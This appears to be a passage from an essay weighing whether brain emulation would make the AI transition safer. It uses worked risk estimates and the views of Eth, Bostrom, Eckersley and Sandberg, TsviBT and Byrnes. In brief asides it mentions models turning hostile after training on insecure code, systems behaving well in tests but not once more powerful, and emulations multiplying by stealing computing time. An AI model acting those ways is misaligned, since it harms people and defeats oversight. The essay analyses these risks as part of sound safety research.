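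1 − (0.95 × 0.88) = 16.4%

Emulation first is therefore safer in this example, despite the extra transition.

But people who set out to build an emulation might learn enough about the brain to build brain-like AI before they could copy anyone. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this, and that brain-like AI carries a 40% risk. The total risk of making the attempt is then

(0.7 × 16.4%) + (0.3 × 40%) = 23.5%

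This is worse than 20%, so trying to build an emulation is a mistake, even though emulation is the safest outcome. With these numbers, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting brain-like AI instead is below about 15%.

Conventional AI might also arrive first despite the attempt, which leaves the risk at 20%. Compared with that, getting emulation first lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points, and getting brain-like AI first raises it by 20. The attempt reduces the total risk only if it is at least 5.6 times as likely to produce emulation first as brain-like AI first.

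The result depends heavily on how much the emulated researchers would help. If they cut the risk of the later transition from 12% to 3%, the total risk if emulation comes first falls to about 8%. Attempting emulation then carries a 17.5% risk even with a 30% chance of getting brain-like AI instead, so the attempt is worth making. Someone who shares Eth's confidence in emulated researchers can therefore accept a much higher chance of getting brain-like AI by accident.

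Bostrom similarly thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that living humans will learn to control advanced AI, and who worry less about brain-like AI and a second transition. It also makes more sense if emulation and other AI would arrive at about the same time, presumably because extra effort couldn't change which comes first if they were decades apart.

### Eth's J-shaped curve

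The example gives brain-like AI the highest risk because Bostrom considers it the most dangerous of the three routes, and Eth agrees. Eth plots how safe he expects an AI to be against how closely it resembles a human brain, and gets a J-shaped curve. He expects AI to get messier as it becomes more like a brain, which makes it harder for its builders to give it the values they choose. An AI that is *very* like a human brain already has human values, but this benefit appears mostly at the far end of the scale. Brain-like AI could therefore be almost as messy as a close copy of a brain but have little of its compassion.

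Invented safety scores, where higher is safer, produce the same shape:

| | Conventional AI | Brain-like AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ease of giving it chosen values** | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Human values it already has** | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total** | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The 6 for conventional AI reflects Eth's picture of programmers devising its algorithms. A network of billions of trained weights is about as messy as a brain-like AI, so it should probably get a 3 instead. Conventional AI then becomes the least safe of the three, and the J-shaped curve becomes a line that only rises.

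The zero for conventional AI also needs to change. Eth called explicitly specifying values such as fairness or happiness "prima facie a Herculean task". He mentioned that AI might learn values from human behaviour and feedback, but thought a shortage of data would limit this. Developers didn't end up needing to write a definition of fairness. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values.

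If we score this as a 3, the total for conventional AI returns to 6 and the J reappears. Conventional AI would then be safer than brain-like AI because it learned from people, whereas Eth expected it to be safer because it would be easier to shape.

A score of 3 may be too generous. A system can describe fairness very well without caring about it. Some language models began to express a wish to harm people after developers trained them to write insecure code. The difficulty now is making sure that an AI acts on human values, rather than explaining those values to it.

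The score for brain-like AI is also uncertain. A learner rewarded only for its bank balance and a learner with carefully designed sympathy could be equally brain-like, but the second would probably be much safer. A language model might also become more like the ruthless money-seeker if its developers relied more on rewards and less on human text. So in the middle of Eth's curve, a system's motives matter more than its overall resemblance to a brain.

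The emulation's high score assumes an accurate copy. Eth thinks small mistakes would be tolerable because brains withstand small disturbances. This is probably true of the fast signalling between neurons, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the slower rules by which neurons change seem more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, some sedatives impair memory, and changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. An emulation with these rules slightly wrong might therefore be like someone permanently on a drug.

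### Computer security and openness

The danger from emulations would also depend on how much computing power was available when they arrived. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Bostrom similarly worries that if a lot of cheap hardware is available when someone first builds human-level AI of any kind, its abilities and numbers could grow very quickly.

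Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. That would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think the safety of brain emulation depends a lot on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security, because an emulation can use extra computing time to run copies of itself. If owners can protect their processors, a group of emulations that wants to grow must buy or earn computing time, and Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe. If processors are easy to break into, an aggressive group could multiply by stealing computing time, and they expect emulation to be more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

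Early emulations would be hard to run on stolen hardware. If each one needs at least 10,000 top-end AI chips working closely together, it couldn't run on scattered, hijacked home computers, and the owner of a data centre would probably notice so many missing chips. Brain-like AI could be a much bigger security problem, because a stolen copy could be hidden almost anywhere if Byrnes is right that a single gaming PC might be enough to run it.

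Eckersley and Sandberg think that making brain emulation technology open would make it safer if operators can protect the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They see some reason to expect that the computers can be protected, so they tentatively recommend open research and free software.

Open research carries another risk, even if the computers are secure. Anyone could use the published discoveries to build brain-like AI without stealing anything, and they would not have to copy human compassion into it.

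### Why half an emulation might be worse than none

At a workshop in 2019, the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the concern that brain emulation research might reveal how intelligence works and so lead to a dangerous AI that nobody would otherwise have built (Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that this wouldn't necessarily happen. Wiley explains that an emulation project may depend more on reproducing what individual neurons do than on understanding the brain's algorithms.

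In 2026, TsviBT, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, argued the opposite. TsviBT thinks a true emulation would be very helpful, because it could make itself more intelligent and help prevent an AI catastrophe. But TsviBT also thinks research towards one would do harm until it fully succeeded, and that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be "quite bad".

Some features of a brain are much harder to copy than others, so researchers will probably reproduce some of them long before they can reproduce a whole person. Those early features may include powerful ways of learning but not what makes people kind. Suppose a team emulates the cortex of a mouse. The emulation might be harmless, but a company could build a version with thousands of times as many neurons and train it on text and code. The company would have no reason to include the circuits that make a mouse want to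 be with other mice, let alone anything resembling human compassion.

A team that filled the gaps in its copy with machine learning could make this worse. TsviBT objects that it is easier to find a mechanism that works than the one people have, so machine learning would make the system more capable without making it much more human. The fly vision networks support this. The team would also have shown AI companies how to turn part of a brain into a useful product.

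Running a project in secret may not solve the problem, because the secret would be hard to keep. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that a few hundred people work on brain emulation, spread across many academic laboratories. A serious project would have to recruit a good share of them, and their former colleagues would probably notice. People would also change jobs before the project ended and take what they knew with them.

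A team could instead try to copy the brain without understanding it, but tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one. Leaving out long-term plasticity would keep other people from getting the brain's learning rules. The emulation might behave like the original for thirty seconds, but it couldn't learn, so TsviBT doubts that it would be much more useful than a language model.

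This argument conflicts with the earlier worry about abrupt progress. If partial emulations are useless, AI companies have little to gain from them, but a complete emulation could arrive with little warning. If partial emulations are useful, progress should be more gradual, but each advance gives AI companies something new to exploit.

One reader objected that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brains, so a few leaks would hardly matter. TsviBT answered that the case for emulation assumes a human brain can do something important that existing AI can't. If so, a project close to success would already have put that ability into a computer, where others could take it. This is a good reply to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but it works less well against those who want them for their values, because a trustworthy emulation could be useful even if AI companies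 had nothing to learn from its abilities.

The amount of harm is very uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would make advanced AI arrive only about a day sooner, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. But this estimate is an average, and most research falls far short of a human emulation, so it is a poor guide to the damage an unusually successful project could do.

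### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain anyway

Byrnes mostly agrees with TsviBT about projects that aim at a complete human emulation. But he makes an exception for one kind of research that such a project would need. Byrnes (2023) argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that mapping the brain's connections could make advanced AI safer. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.)

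Byrnes wants researchers to understand the steering subsystem first and the cortex much later. If they worked in the opposite order, people would have learning algorithms powerful enough for AGI before anyone knew how to make a machine compassionate. Byrnes says the field is heading that way, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions. When they do study reward, they mostly ask how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned, while Byrnes is more interested in how the brain determines what to reward.

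A connectome might help correct this imbalance. Connections in the cortex largely record what an animal has already learned, like the weights of a trained chess program, which let you run the program but don't directly reveal how its makers trained it. Neuroscientists have also already published a huge amount about the cortex, so he expects another map to add little.

He expects a map of the steering subsystem to be much more useful. Scientists know a lot about its hunger circuits, because of their relevance to obesity, but have neglected many others. A map could help them choose which cells to study next, though they would still need experiments to find out what those cells do.

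In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne similarly argue that the deeper brain structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour could offer clues about which rewards to give an AI. The best existing maps of mammalian brains cover small pieces of cortex and leave these structures out. Developers of language models currently rely heavily on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which Marblestone and Payne consider a workaround that trains a model's outward behaviour.

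TsviBT doubts that the safety benefit would be large, and points out that a map of the whole brain would include the cortex, which anyone could then study. Byrnes's argument is therefore a stronger case for mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem than for mapping the whole brain. But Byrnes acknowledges that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so a map of a mouse's brain might lack the circuits that matter most. He also wants the maps to include neuropeptides.

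He once saw a further benefit, which now looks remote. He would normally expect researchers to understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AI before they could emulate a person. If complete maps of human brains already existed by then, emulation might follow soon afterwards, though it could still take years. For example, the brain's algorithms might run best on a chip with memories stored in a different format, and engineers might be unable to convert a person's memories without losing some.

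In 2023, Byrnes hoped that scientists might map a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human brain in the 2030s. No one has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain, so a map of the human steering subsystem may come too late to influence the first very powerful AI.

### After conventional AI came first

When Bostrom and Eth were writing, nobody had built a powerful general-purpose AI, so people could still hope that emulation would come first. Conventional systems now prove new theorems and help to build their successors, while emulation is still at the stage of fly brains. Max Schons, who worked on the 2025 brain emulation report, guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he adds that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

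More advanced AI could speed up brain emulation but couldn't remove all the physical work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with superintelligent help, emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Researchers would then have to test their methods on at least one mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. Scanning one human brain in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes.

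The first transition will therefore almost certainly be to conventional AI. In the earlier example, that transition carried a 20% risk. If 15 of those 20 percentage points come from the years before anyone can build an emulation, emulations that halved the remaining 5 points would lower the total risk by only 2.5 points.

They could help more if countries agreed to halt conventional AI for long enough to develop emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to work out what $100 million of research now would be worth in that case. It might speed up emulation by about ten days, which would raise the chance of getting emulations before the halt collapsed by roughly 0.3 percentage points. The author gives a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that countries would agree to a halt, and assumes that getting emulations in time would then reduce the risk of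 catastrophe by 10 percentage points:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive today, this is equivalent to saving about 25,000 lives, so the money wouldn't necessarily be wasted. The author still judges the investment probably not cost-effective. All the inputs are guesses, and the result would be ten times as large if a useful halt were ten times as likely.

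The case for using emulations in place of other AI has also weakened. Supporters suggested that emulations could do the work companies would otherwise want from other AI, which would make the other AI easier to ban. But companies already use conventional systems for much of that work, and an early emulation would cost an estimated 40 to 200 times as much per hour of thinking as a skilled human employee.

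*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also questions whether emulations would be more trustworthy, partly because researchers can see more of what happens inside language models. However, the operators of an emulation could record every simulated spike, so its workings would be no more hidden than a language model's. Language models are instead easier to study because researchers have practised on them for years and can test them cheaply. At $40,000 an hour, giving an emulation 1,000 one-hour tests at human speed would cost $40 million.

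Knowing what the original person was like would still be an advantage of an emulation. An accurate, unedited copy of a decent and stable person would probably be safer than a conventional system with the same abilities, at least in circumstances like those the person had faced. A conventional system may behave well in every test for reasons that stop applying when it becomes more powerful.

The weights of today's conventional systems normally stay fixed after training, which makes these systems easier to check because testers can examine the same model that customers will use. A brain-derived system that kept learning would change after the tests, so its operators would have to keep checking it.

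Competition with conventional AI could also make emulations less safe. At the 2019 workshop, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn doubted that emulation would help people keep up with AI, comparing it to helping horses compete with cars. According to Wiley, he also suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of capable emulations that weren't quite human, and that losing some of their humanity might bring other advantages. A company whose emulated workers cost far more than its rivals' AI would have good reason to edit them for productivity, even though each edit would weaken the main reason for trusting them.
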